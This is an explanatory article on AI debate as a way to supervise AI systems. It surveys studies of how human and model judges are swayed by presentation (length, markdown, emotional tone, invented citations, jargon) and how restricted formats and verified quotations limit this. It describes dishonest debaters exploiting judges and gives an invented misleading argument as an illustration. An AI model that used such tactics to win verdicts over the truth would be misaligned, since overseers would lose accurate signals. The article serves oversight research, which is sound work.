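# Removing rhetoric from AI debates: neutral rewriting, restricted formats and style control

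## How AI debates are judged, and where presentation enters

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems. Two systems argue opposing sides of a question, and a judge, who may be a person or another model, reads the exchange and decides which is right. The judge usually knows less or reasons less well than the debaters. Developers can use the verdict as an answer to the question or to train the debaters to argue more like the winner.

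Debate addresses the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise a system on tasks its supervisors cannot check by themselves. A common way to train chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training teaches the model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Debate is meant to help the raters by adding a second expert with a motive to expose the first. But judges also respond to length, a confident tone and technical vocabulary, and researchers disagree about whether to remove these from AI debates or leave the opposing debater to deal with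 them.

### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Two debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the question, answers and statements, then picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so a debater gains as much from exposing a flaw in the other's case as from building its own.

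Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends at a statement the judge can assess, once the other side no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The debaters have followed one line of argument to a small claim without listing every fact about beaches and weather. Because both want to win, their choice of that line is evidence about the arguments they didn't make. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language summary, compares this process to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury.

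Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. They replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm $H$ that reads a text and outputs yes or no. If one agent may give it a supporting argument $x$, the judge can settle any question $q$ for which a good $x$ is easy to check, written $\exists x\, H(q,x)$. If an opponent may answer with $y$, the verdict is yes only when there is some $x$ for which $H$ outputs yes whatever the reply, written $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$. With many rounds of replies and perfect play, a fast judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in board games of limited length. The theorem allows the judge to be chosen to suit the problem, but human judges can't be designed this way, and Irving and colleagues treated it as an open, empirical question whether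 people judge well enough for the argument to carry over.

The proposal therefore rests on a claim about people, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues hoped that, if this holds, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium (where neither side can gain by changing strategy). Persuasion was thus part of the design from the start. No rule forces a debater to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. Most experiments, however, assign one side the correct answer and the other a wrong one, since otherwise there might be no lie to test, hence the terms "honest debater" and "dishonest debater."

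Their one measured experiment used no language. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest and a dishonest debater each committed to a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The dishonest debater could not alter pixels, but it could choose misleading ones. Its wins clustered on the digits 8 and 9, whereas the judge's errors on random pixels showed no obvious pattern. Irving and colleagues suspected that this was because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, which stopped the honest one from disproving an 8 by pointing to a black spot. The dishonest debater could therefore exploit a weakness in the judge with accurate evidence alone, and the restriction on what the honest debater could show had probably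 helped to create that weakness.

### Consultancy, and the verdict as a reward

Researchers measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues to the judge for one answer. Michael and colleagues assigned their consultant the wrong answer half the time, and described this setup as a worst case of RLHF, in which the expert is sometimes deliberately dishonest.

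Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people as debaters and judges, twelve from New York University's debate team. The questions concerned science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of verbatim quotation, which the software highlighted as genuine. Consultants got twice both allowances. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In consultancy, 52% of the errors came from consultants obscuring the relevant evidence, which more skilled consultants would presumably do better. In debate, 46% of the errors came from honest debaters missing an argument, which more skilled debaters would do less often. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, Michael and colleagues found no difference between the two formats.

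Results since then depend heavily on who judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people their opinions on little-known technical topics before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Among model judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

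These figures describe judges who are trying to be right. The debaters are trying to do something else, and the scoring rules that Michael and colleagues wrote for their participants show the difference exactly. A judge who ended the session after $t$ extra rounds scored

$$S_{\text{judge}} = \log_2 p^* - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p^*$ is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer. A debater scored

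$$S_i = \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the judge gave to that debater's own answer. The truth appears in the first formula and not in the second. A dishonest debater who moves the judge from 50% to 90% improves from −1 to about −0.15, which is just what an honest one would get for the same shift.

Training works the same way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), one model played both the proposer, which solved a mathematics problem, and the critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. If a fraction $r$ of those verdicts favoured the proposer, the proposer's reward was $r$ and the critic's was $1-r$, so six votes out of eight gave 0.75 and 0.25. Training then adjusted the model towards outputs that earned more reward. Kenton and colleagues knew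 the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, because debate is meant for tasks where nobody has an answer key. Human judges are too slow to read every debate, so Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of them. A good predictor would also reproduce the verdicts that people give for bad reasons.

*Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of debates that OpenAI ran between people in 2019, illustrates the danger with the example of hiring a physicist. It argues that paying the physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson encourages lazy and incorrect answers. When a debater wins through the judge's errors instead of through correct arguments, researchers call this judge exploitation or judge hacking.

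### Content and presentation

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest, but rejected the idea because nobody has a definition of honesty to check against, so the two could collude on a consistent lie. They also imagined a debater who makes one emotionally powerful point and one weak one. The opponent shows that the weak point was misleading, but the judge still believes the powerful one.

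That case suggests a distinction between an argument's content and its presentation. Content is the claims, evidence and inferences the argument offers. Presentation is everything else that reaches the judge, including length, layout, tone, confidence, emphasis and order. As a first approximation, two arguments have the same content if an expert who accepted one would have no grounds to reject the other.

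Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used a similar division between content and presentation in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had language models write debates about detective stories with known culprits. A "content plan" fixed each speech's arguments and facts, and a "style plan" governed its wording. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit one of four weaknesses in judges: attachment to whatever comes first, tolerance of fallacies, respect for jargon, or preference for length. Each of 369 human judges read one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong.

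Two design choices affect how much to read into that number. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritings that had already swayed at least one of six model judges, so the figure covers only tricks that had passed this screening. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never got to answer the rewritten version.

The two plans were also not fully separate. Making a speech longer required an extra supporting reason, and exploiting first impressions required moving information around, so the researchers had to change the content plan for both. A fallacy is a bad inference, so it already counts as content under the definition above.

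### An ice cube with an air bubble

One question in the 2019 debates asked whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. Barnes and colleagues liked such questions because debaters who understand the physics reliably answer them correctly, while even attentive judges often don't.

The water level stays the same when the ice melts. Physics Van's *Floating Ice*, a University of Illinois page, explains why for an ordinary cube, using Archimedes' principle that a floating object displaces its own weight of water. A cube of mass $m$ takes up a volume $m/\rho$ below the surface, where $\rho$ is the density of water, and the water it melts into has that same volume. An air bubble in the ice makes no visible difference, because air weighs so little. The question comes from L. C. Epstein's book *Thinking Physics*, which has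 icebergs in brim-full baths. A forum user, neorich, reports the book's answers in *icebergs in baths what happens to water level*. The bath with the air bubble stays brim-full. The level falls if the iceberg contains an iron spike, because the spike displaces its own weight of water while it floats with the ice but only its own volume once it has sunk. Melting ice also cools the water and shrinks it very slightly, according to Physics Van's *Ice Cube Floating in a Glass of Water* (2007).

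Here are two arguments a judge might receive. Both are inventions for illustration. The honest debater writes:

The level stays the same. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water. The ice weighs the same after melting, so its meltwater exactly fills the space the cube took up below the surface. The air in the bubble weighs almost nothing and goes off into the room.

The dishonest debater writes:

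> The level rises, and the physics leaves no room for doubt. The trapped air works like a life jacket, holding the cube high in the water. As the cube melts, the air escapes and the remaining ice settles deeper, displacing more water. This is simply Archimedes' principle, applied with care. Anyone who recites the rule for a solid cube has missed the bubble, the one feature that makes this cube different.

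The second argument's extra length, claim of certainty, appeal to a famous name, vivid image and suggestion that disagreement is careless are all presentation. Without them, the argument is 33 words long: the level rises; the trapped air holds the cube high in the water; as the cube melts, the air escapes and the remaining ice settles deeper; ice that sits deeper displaces more water.

In the 2019 debates, a dishonest debater argued that an iceberg sinks lower when its air escapes, so it displaces more water and the water spills over. The mistake is in the word "displaces", and it remains after the argument is trimmed. The ice may well take up more room below the surface than before, but only by moving into room that the air used to occupy, and the total depends on the weight, which has not changed. Whenever the honest side challenged a step, the dishonest debater could use "the iceberg"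 to mean either the ice with its air or the ice alone, whichever suited.

### Where to intervene

Someone who wants verdicts to follow content has four places to act.

- The rules for debaters. A restricted format limits what they may submit, for instance by capping words or admitting only claims with evidence attached. The evidence may have to be a verified quote, one that a program has matched against the source text. Kenton and colleagues capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words after critics in early runs had learned to win by writing at length.
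- The text. Debaters write as they like, and a trusted paraphraser, a model or person with no stake in the result, rewrites every argument into one neutral style before the judge sees it. This is style normalization. The life jacket would go, and so would "no room for doubt".
- The scores. The judge reads the original arguments, and a statistician afterwards estimates from many verdicts how much length or formatting contributed and subtracts it. This is style control. It corrects a ranking of debaters more naturally than it corrects the verdict on one ice cube.
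- The judge. Irving and colleagues suggested majority votes, extra weight for people who judge well, better instructions and practice. Liu and colleagues point to the checklists proposed for courtroom judges and the scoring rubrics of competitive debate. Carro and colleagues tried panels: weighted voting raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no panel design significantly improved the model judges.

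A fifth view is that the opponent is enough protection against rhetoric. The opponent gains by exposing unfounded confidence, and can do so in ways that no rule-writer foresaw. In the ice cube example, an honest debater would ask whether "displaces" counts the space the air took up, and either answer breaks the argument. Irving and colleagues relied on the opponent even in the extreme case where a system tries to manipulate the judge's mind, since the opponent wins by pointing it out. They also wanted statements too short for any single one to manipulate the judge, which is already a rule about presentation. There is some evidence for the underlying claim that lying convincingly is harder than arguing honestly. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found models most persuasive when they defended positions that matched their own beliefs.

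However, the protection depends on the opponent's ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a proposer and a critic on programming and logic problems. Debate improved the verdicts only when the critic was better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was alone. Most of the gain came from the critic's opening stance, and the rebuttals made the verdicts neither better nor worse.

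## Presentation features that sway human and model judges

If rebuttals made no difference in the tests by Elasky and colleagues, the judges may have been deciding partly on things unrelated to the arguments. Researchers have tested whether judges are swayed by features such as length, formatting, emotive language, invented citations, jargon and the order of the answers. Some of the best-known effects on model judges have shrunk or reversed in the newest models.

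### How to isolate one feature

If a judge picks the longer of two answers 70% of the time, that is weak evidence of a bias towards length, because longer answers are often more complete. When the feature a judge favours usually accompanies the better answer, the judge's reliance on it can also go unnoticed. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that models judging answers to questions about images tend to favour the more informative answer. In the original data this habit was misleading in only 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers resampled the data so that the habit was misleading in half the pairs, accuracy fell to just above guessing.

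A better experiment changes one feature, keeps the claims the same and counts how many verdicts change. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, write the judge's verdict as

$$J = f(\{Q_i\}, \{Z_i\}, C),$$

where $Q_i$ is how well answer $i$ does the task, $Z_i$ is its irrelevant attributes (such as tone and length) and $C$ is the surrounding context. A judge is biased if its verdict shifts systematically with $Z_i$ or $C$ while every $Q_i$ stays the same. A judge that believes 7 is the square root of 36 because 7 times 7 is 36 has only made an error. In the ice cube debate, a judge who misses the shifting meaning of "displaces" also makes an error. A judge who sides with the wrong answer only once the life jacket appears in it is biased.

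Judges also change their verdicts by chance when they read the same pair twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract these changes. Their measure is the excess,

$$E = CR - RR,$$

where $CR$ is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the judge sees an identical prompt again, and $RR$ is the share that stay the same when one feature changes. In their worked example, a judge reverses 10 verdicts in 100 by chance and the feature reverses 20. Chance undoes 2 of those 20 and reverses 8 others, so the experimenter sees 26 changes against 10 and reports an excess of 16. The measure can therefore understate a bias, but it doesn't overstate one. Lukassen and colleagues call something a bias only if the whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5 verdicts in 100.

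Test results also depend on which answer has the feature. A judge biased against padding looks robust if the padding is on the worse answer, because the bias only leads to errors when the better answer is padded. Lukassen and colleagues took most of their material from an older benchmark, CALM, which had put padding and invented citations on the worse answer, and they added tests with both on the better one.

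### Model judges

Lukassen and colleagues tested five judges current in 2026 (Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol) and two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Each judge saw about 13,000 altered prompts and was told to ignore the order and length of the answers. The tone and padding tests used pairs of correct answers to mathematics and science questions, one clearer than the other. The citation tests used pairs of answers to a wide range of questions, and the labels for the better answer came from an existing dataset. The table gives the share of verdicts that favoured the better answer before and after the change.

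| Feature added | Judge | Before | Added to the worse answer | Added to the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional tone | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 82% | 71% |
| | Median of the 2026 judges | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Invented citation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59% | 47% | 65% |
| | Median of the 2026 judges | 67% | 89% | 31% |
| Padding | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| | Median of the 2026 judges | 97% | 98% | 85% |

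GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured answers with padding and citations, but the 2026 judges marked them down. Their accuracy rose to 89% when the invented citation was on the worse answer because they avoided the citation wherever it appeared, not because their judgment was better. With these judges, a dishonest debater would gain nothing by padding a wrong answer or inventing a book to support it, and an honest debater could lose by padding a correct one.

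Emotional tone had the largest effect. Each better answer was rewritten by GPT-4-Turbo to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful.

 

The median 2026 judge kept 56% of its verdicts when the better answer was rewritten in a cheerful tone, but only 20% when it was rewritten in an angry one. Such rewrites can change more than tone, though. The two answers in each pair differed mainly in clarity, and a fearful rewrite of a mathematics solution is probably less clear. Some rewrites reversed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none, which Lukassen and colleagues take as a sign that certain rewrites may have changed more than they should. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) is partly reassuring, because its human raters saw no measurable loss of quality in answers that a model had rewritten for length, tone or citations. But those were different rewrites of different answers, so the effect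 of tone on the 2026 judges could still be much smaller than the figures in the table.

The citations raise a similar doubt. They were fake and sometimes implausible, so a judge may have been right to distrust them. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) still points to a real problem, though it tested seven models on answering questions rather than judging answers. When a true claim came with a fabricated citation, every model became more likely to deny the claim, by 3 to 22 percentage points, whereas a careful reader would discard the citation and keep the fact. The prestige of the supposed journal or publisher made no difference.

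Formatting has a large effect, at least on models from 2024 and 2025. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the notation that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. An unbiased judge should call a tie. Soumik scored each judge by the share of verdicts for the markdown version minus the share for the plain one:

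- Gemini 2.5 Pro: +0.76
- Gemini 2.5 Flash: +0.72
- Claude Sonnet 4: +0.68
- Llama 3.3-70B: +0.40
- GPT-4o: +0.10

A score of +0.76 with no ties would mean that markdown won 88 times in 100. Soumik also swapped which answer came first, so order cannot explain the preference. Two human annotators read 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it between 73% and 97% of the time on the same pairs. Two annotators is a very small sample, but the gap is wide. The test compared only markdown with plain prose, not other differences of style.

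Soumik tested the effect of length separately from that of content. In 50 pairs, a model had expanded an answer to nearly three times its length without adding facts. In 25 others, Soumik cut a full answer to about 40% of its length, so that the longer one was better. A judge who only counted words would prefer the longer text in both sets. All five judges chose the complete answer over the cut one in at least 88% of cases. On the expanded answers, Llama (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) preferred the longer text, GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04) and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter one (−0.12).

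*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found far less length bias. It tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot questions, and every judge scored below 0.011. The study warns against generalising from one set of instructions and one way of measuring length. The results may differ partly because Soumik's pairs gave the judge little except length to choose by, whereas ordinary answers differ in many ways. A small average bias may still matter when training debaters, since Kenton and colleagues had to cap their critics' length after the critics learned to win by writing at length.

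The order of the answers now barely affects the strongest judges. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the two answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 37 verdicts in 100 beyond chance and GPT-4o changed 21, but none of the five 2026 judges changed more than 6. Soumik's scores for order were also tiny, at 0.04 or less. Telling the 2026 judges that 90% of people preferred the worse answer, or that a famous model had written it, also had very little effect.

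Other labels have swayed older model judges. *The Silent Judge* (2025) put different labels on answers, swapped the labels, and counted how often the verdict changed. Models most preferred answers labelled as expert work, followed by those labelled as human work, a language model's work, and work of unknown origin. On one dataset, GPT-4o shifted 16% of its verdicts towards answers dated 2025 over answers dated 1950, while Gemini shifted 4%. A debater can supply the expert label by claiming to be an expert.

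A judge's preference for text like its own is harder to test, because researchers can't change who wrote an answer without changing its words. Soumik cites 2024 work by Panickssery and colleagues, which found that models favour their own outputs. In Soumik's original comparison of answers by Gemini and Claude, the judges did not consistently prefer answers from their own model family. Two models' answers may also differ in accuracy or completeness, so a judge that prefers its own text could be choosing the better answer.

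Zhou and colleagues tested 12 features, including confident tone and technical detail. A confident version of an answer might begin with "Undoubtedly", and a technical one might add figures and terminology. They started with 500 human-rated pairs of answers for each feature and used a strong model to discard pairs where the edit had changed which answer was better. They found consistent biases across 18 judges, but these varied a lot from one judge to another. Neither Lukassen and colleagues nor Soumik tested confidence on its own, so its effect on the newest judges is less certain than that of emotional tone.

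Typed decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. The median 2026 language-model judge costs 37 times as much, so typed decision models are attractive when training needs many verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them. Order biased all eight, changing between 8 and 24 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, and a claimed majority biased five. A claimed majority changed 6 verdicts in 100 for Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 26 and 27 for the two tested models derived from it.

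A swapped order, a claimed majority, an invented citation or an emotional tone also moved the typical decision model's probability by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of prompts without changing its verdict. The verdicts that did change were mostly ones the model had held with low confidence. Excluding the tests of tone and of citations on the better answer, 30% of verdicts held with under 60% confidence flipped, compared with 3% of those held with over 90%. A training method that rewards debaters according to the judge's probability would reward the smaller shifts even when the verdict stayed the same.

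### Human judges

The best-studied case in people is irrelevant neuroscience. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) gave readers descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation that either gave a real reason or merely restated the finding. Half of each kind also included an irrelevant remark about the brain. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one of the items, which describes how people who know a fact tend to overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation is that they have trouble taking another person's point of view. The bad one, that they make more mistakes when they judge other people's knowledge, only restates the finding. The irrelevant remark is that brain scans trace this tendency to circuits in the frontal lobe.

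The original experiments had 81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts. All three groups rated good explanations above bad ones. The remark about the brain raised the ratings of bad explanations among novices and students but not among experts, who rated good explanations lower when it was included.

Väth and colleagues repeated the test in a preregistered online study of 430 people with varying expertise. Good explanations again scored higher, and the irrelevant remark again raised ratings mostly among less expert readers. In their statistical model, a good explanation raised the log-odds of a higher rating by 0.70. The remark raised them by 0.33 at average expertise, and by 0.45 less for each standard deviation of expertise above that. This works out to about +1.0 for readers without a high school diploma, which is larger than the effect of a good explanation, and about −0.5 for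 established neuroscientists. Only 37 people had no diploma, so the +1.0 relies on the assumption that the effect changes steadily with expertise.

Väth and colleagues did not replicate the original study's finding that the neuroscience remark helped bad explanations in particular, as they found no significant difference between its effects on good and bad ones. Over several years, they also gave the item about knowledge to 887 students in a classroom, each of whom rated one version on a scale from −2 to 2. The good explanation scored 0.83 without the remark and 0.28 with it, while the bad one scored −0.04 without it and 0.07 with it. On this item, the remark mainly lowered ratings of the good explanation. The choice of item mattered about as much as the quality of the explanation, so a study with only a few items could easily give misleading results.

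Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin that pooled 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a mild but reliable influence on laypeople. The influence was stronger on readers' satisfaction than on jury verdicts or on how convincing readers found an argument. Debate judges give verdicts, so satisfaction ratings probably overstate how much they would be swayed.

*Idea Technology and Ideology* describes an experiment closer to debate, in which Weisberg and colleagues asked people to choose between a good and a bad explanation. They usually chose the good one, except when only the bad one mentioned neuroscience. Any reference to the brain was enough, even without technical vocabulary. Pictures seem to matter less than words. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) reviews work in which brain images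 added nothing to text that already mentioned neuroscience.

*People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* lists earlier findings that readers prefer explanations that are longer, give more causes, or attach an empty label to the phenomenon. Several studies cited by Väth and colleagues found that the extra words neuroscience adds to an explanation do not fully account for its appeal.

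The human evidence is thinner for the other features. Lukassen and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Chen and colleagues in which invented references and rich formatting swayed people as well as models. Liu and colleagues measured an 8.6-point shift in debates, but that figure combines the effects of jargon, length, order and fallacies, so it does not show the effect of any one of them. The neuroscience experiments varied neither confidence nor emotion.

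### Where people and models differ

No experiment here tests people and current models on the same full set of changes, and the scales differ, so a satisfaction rating cannot be converted into a count of reversed verdicts. In the clearest direct comparison, Soumik's, most models favored markdown far more than the two annotators did.

Human and model judges show a similar gap when they compare stories. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had people and model judges compare stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, with stories by models that do not. People preferred the reasoning models' stories 55.2% of the time, while model judges preferred them 98.3% of the time. The human readers disagreed among themselves, and the model judges were almost unanimous. The same judging method had agreed closely with people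 on earlier material. The stories differed in content as well as style, so the comparison is weaker than one with fixed content, and the paper attributes only part of the gap to surface style.

The same feature may even have opposite effects on people and models. Laypeople gave bad explanations credit for including irrelevant science, and fake references swayed Chen and colleagues' human judges, but the 2026 model judges penalized invented citations, emotional language and padding. A debater trying to persuade a lay reader might therefore add material that loses votes with a model.

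Expertise protects people from being swayed by irrelevant neuroscience, but greater capability has not protected models from presentation effects. In response to emotional tone, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 17 more verdicts per 100 than expected by chance, and the 2026 judges changed 29 to 38 more. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* likewise found that the harm done by fabricated citations to true claims did not vary consistently with a model's size or capability.

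## The case for restricting what debaters may say

Newer models are still affected by presentation, so one option is to limit how much of it debaters can submit. The case for a restricted format doesn't depend on knowing the judge's weaknesses in advance. A ban on emotive language blocks only that tactic, and debaters trying to win will look for others that work. Limiting debaters to short claims and checkable evidence leaves them fewer tactics to try.

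A word cap leaves less room for padding and repetition, and it keeps each claim small enough for a judge to assess. An evidence rule makes certain lies impossible. Irving and colleagues thought debate could not work without some evidence of this kind when the judge cannot see everything the debaters see. For example, a judge learns nothing from a debate about how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the result.

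### Debates about pictures

The tightest format has no arguments in it, only evidence, as in the 2018 digit game of Irving and colleagues. Even there, a great deal depended on one further rule, that debaters had to commit to their digit at the start. Without it, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the dishonest side, which could change its story as the pixels appeared. The honest debater's win rates were:

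| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, no commitment | Honest wins, commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

With four pixels, forcing the dishonest debater to stick to one lie was worth more than the rest of the game put together.

Irving and colleagues also designed a looser picture game for people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. They may say anything and draw rectangles on a blank copy of the image, but each may reveal only one pixel during the debate. For example, Alice might truthfully say that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The debate continues until they disagree about the colour of a single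 pixel, which Alice reveals. Most claims never need checking, because a debater who knows that a claim about a pixel is false can disprove it by revealing that pixel, and not doing so amounts to admitting the claim is true. Irving and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to lie" in informal play, but left formal experiments for later.

The 2018 digit experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it could not show whether the opponent was responsible for the gain. A 2026 version added consultancy, in which the player has no opponent. The researchers divided each image into 36 cells, showed the judge four, and computed the best possible choice of cells for each player. They used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs, each in an original and a statistically altered version. They mainly measured how often the player's chosen answer was correct, which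 matters most if developers intend to use that answer.

The judge was trained on randomly chosen cells and then frozen. A consultant that also revealed cells at random usually did best by naming the true class. As the consultant selected cells more carefully to persuade the judge, its answers became less accurate on all six image datasets, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points, even though every cell it revealed was genuine. Adding an opponent largely stopped the decline, and with selection at full strength, debate was 4.8 to 22.9 points more accurate than consultancy.

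That is evidence for having an opponent and against relying on restriction alone. But debate beat the random-cell consultant by at most 2.9 points, so the opponent mostly kept misleading cells away from the judge and added little information. When the researchers trained the judge on cells that the players had chosen, debate's advantage disappeared. On digits, with a judge that could see the players' answers, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best form of debate 94.1%.

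Four cells were enough for the frozen judge to match the 99.2% accuracy of a classifier that had seen the whole digit, if a helper picked the four that best supported that classifier's answer. The difficulty was getting a self-interested player to pick those cells. These judges were very small networks, though, and the researchers did not rule out that better judges would gain more from debate.

### Evidence that debaters can select but not forge

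In Paul Milgrom's 1981 economic model of this situation, a seller knows how good a product is and can withhold facts about it but cannot falsify them. A sensible buyer assumes the worst about whatever the seller leaves out. The seller of the best product therefore discloses everything, the seller of the second-best does the same to avoid being taken for something worse, and so on down. As a result, buyers can infer that a seller who stays silent has a bad product.

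The model assumes a buyer who knows what a seller could have disclosed and is suspicious when it is missing. A judge who has never seen the source text often can't tell what is missing. Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition between informed parties can make up for a listener's lack of sophistication, provided the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In a zero-sum debate the two sides' interests are completely opposed, so each side has a reason to reveal what the other hides.

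Full disclosure also takes time to read. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) treats debate as a way for an uninformed listener to extract information from two informed debaters, and examines which rules give the listener the best chance of reaching the right conclusion under constraints. In its example, five facts bear on a decision, each favouring side A or side B, and the listener wants to side with the majority. The debaters know all five facts, but each can reveal only those that favour its own side, and the listener can take in only two.

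Suppose all 32 combinations of facts are equally likely and only A speaks. If any two favourable facts are enough to win, A wins wrongly in the ten cases where it has exactly two. With the facts numbered 1 to 5, a better rule requires A to show either two facts from {1, 2, 3} or both facts from {4, 5}. Any three favourable facts include such a pair, so A never loses when it deserves to win. A wins wrongly only when it has exactly two favourable facts and both are in the same group, which happens in 4 of the 32 cases.

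Now let A show one fact and B answer with one. The listener still takes in two facts at most, but the rule can specify which replies count:

| A opens with | A loses if B can show |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 3 |

The listener now errs in only 3 of 32 cases. A wrongly wins when the only facts supporting it are 1 and 2, or 3 and 4, and wrongly loses when they are 1, 4 and 5. No other rule in which A opens and B replies produces fewer errors.

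In this table, fact 5 is a good answer to fact 2 but does not answer fact 1, even though the five facts matter equally. A judge who seems to weigh the same evidence differently depending on what it answers may therefore be judging well. *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* makes the general point that when a listener can process only a limited amount, such a pattern need not be a rhetorical fallacy and may be part of the best available rule.

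The example suggests that if the judge's attention is limited in an AI debate, some of it should go to a reply, and the rules should define what counts as a reply. The example assumes that the judge applies the rule perfectly and never misreads a fact, so it covers selective evidence but not rhetoric.

### Quotations

Limiting debaters to quotation applies the picture format to text. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (2019), agents could only select sentences from a passage to support an assigned answer, and a question-answering model acted as judge. Their selections also swayed judge models they had not targeted. Given evidence from the most widely persuasive agents, those models chose the supported answer over 46% of the time, more often than without it. However, every agent was most convincing to the judge model it was built to convince, especially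 agents that searched for sentences by querying that judge directly. This suggests that agents limited to quotation can still learn to exploit a particular judge's weaknesses.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let debaters use quotations and a limited amount of prose. Like Michael and colleagues before them, they used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. They kept only difficult questions, which all readers with unlimited time answered correctly but fewer than half answered correctly after 45 seconds with the story. Judges chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

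A program searched the story for an exact match to every passage that a debater marked as a quotation, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge saw matching passages labelled as verified and the rest as unverified, with an instruction to trust only verified quotes. Debaters wrote simultaneously for three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn, or 900 in the whole transcript. Consultants got 300 words per turn, so that judges read the same amount in both formats.

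Model judges were right 48% of the time without help, 54% after consultancy and 76% after debate. Human judges scored 60%, 78% and 88%. Their score after debate was close to the 89% that readers with access to the story had scored on the wider set of difficult questions.

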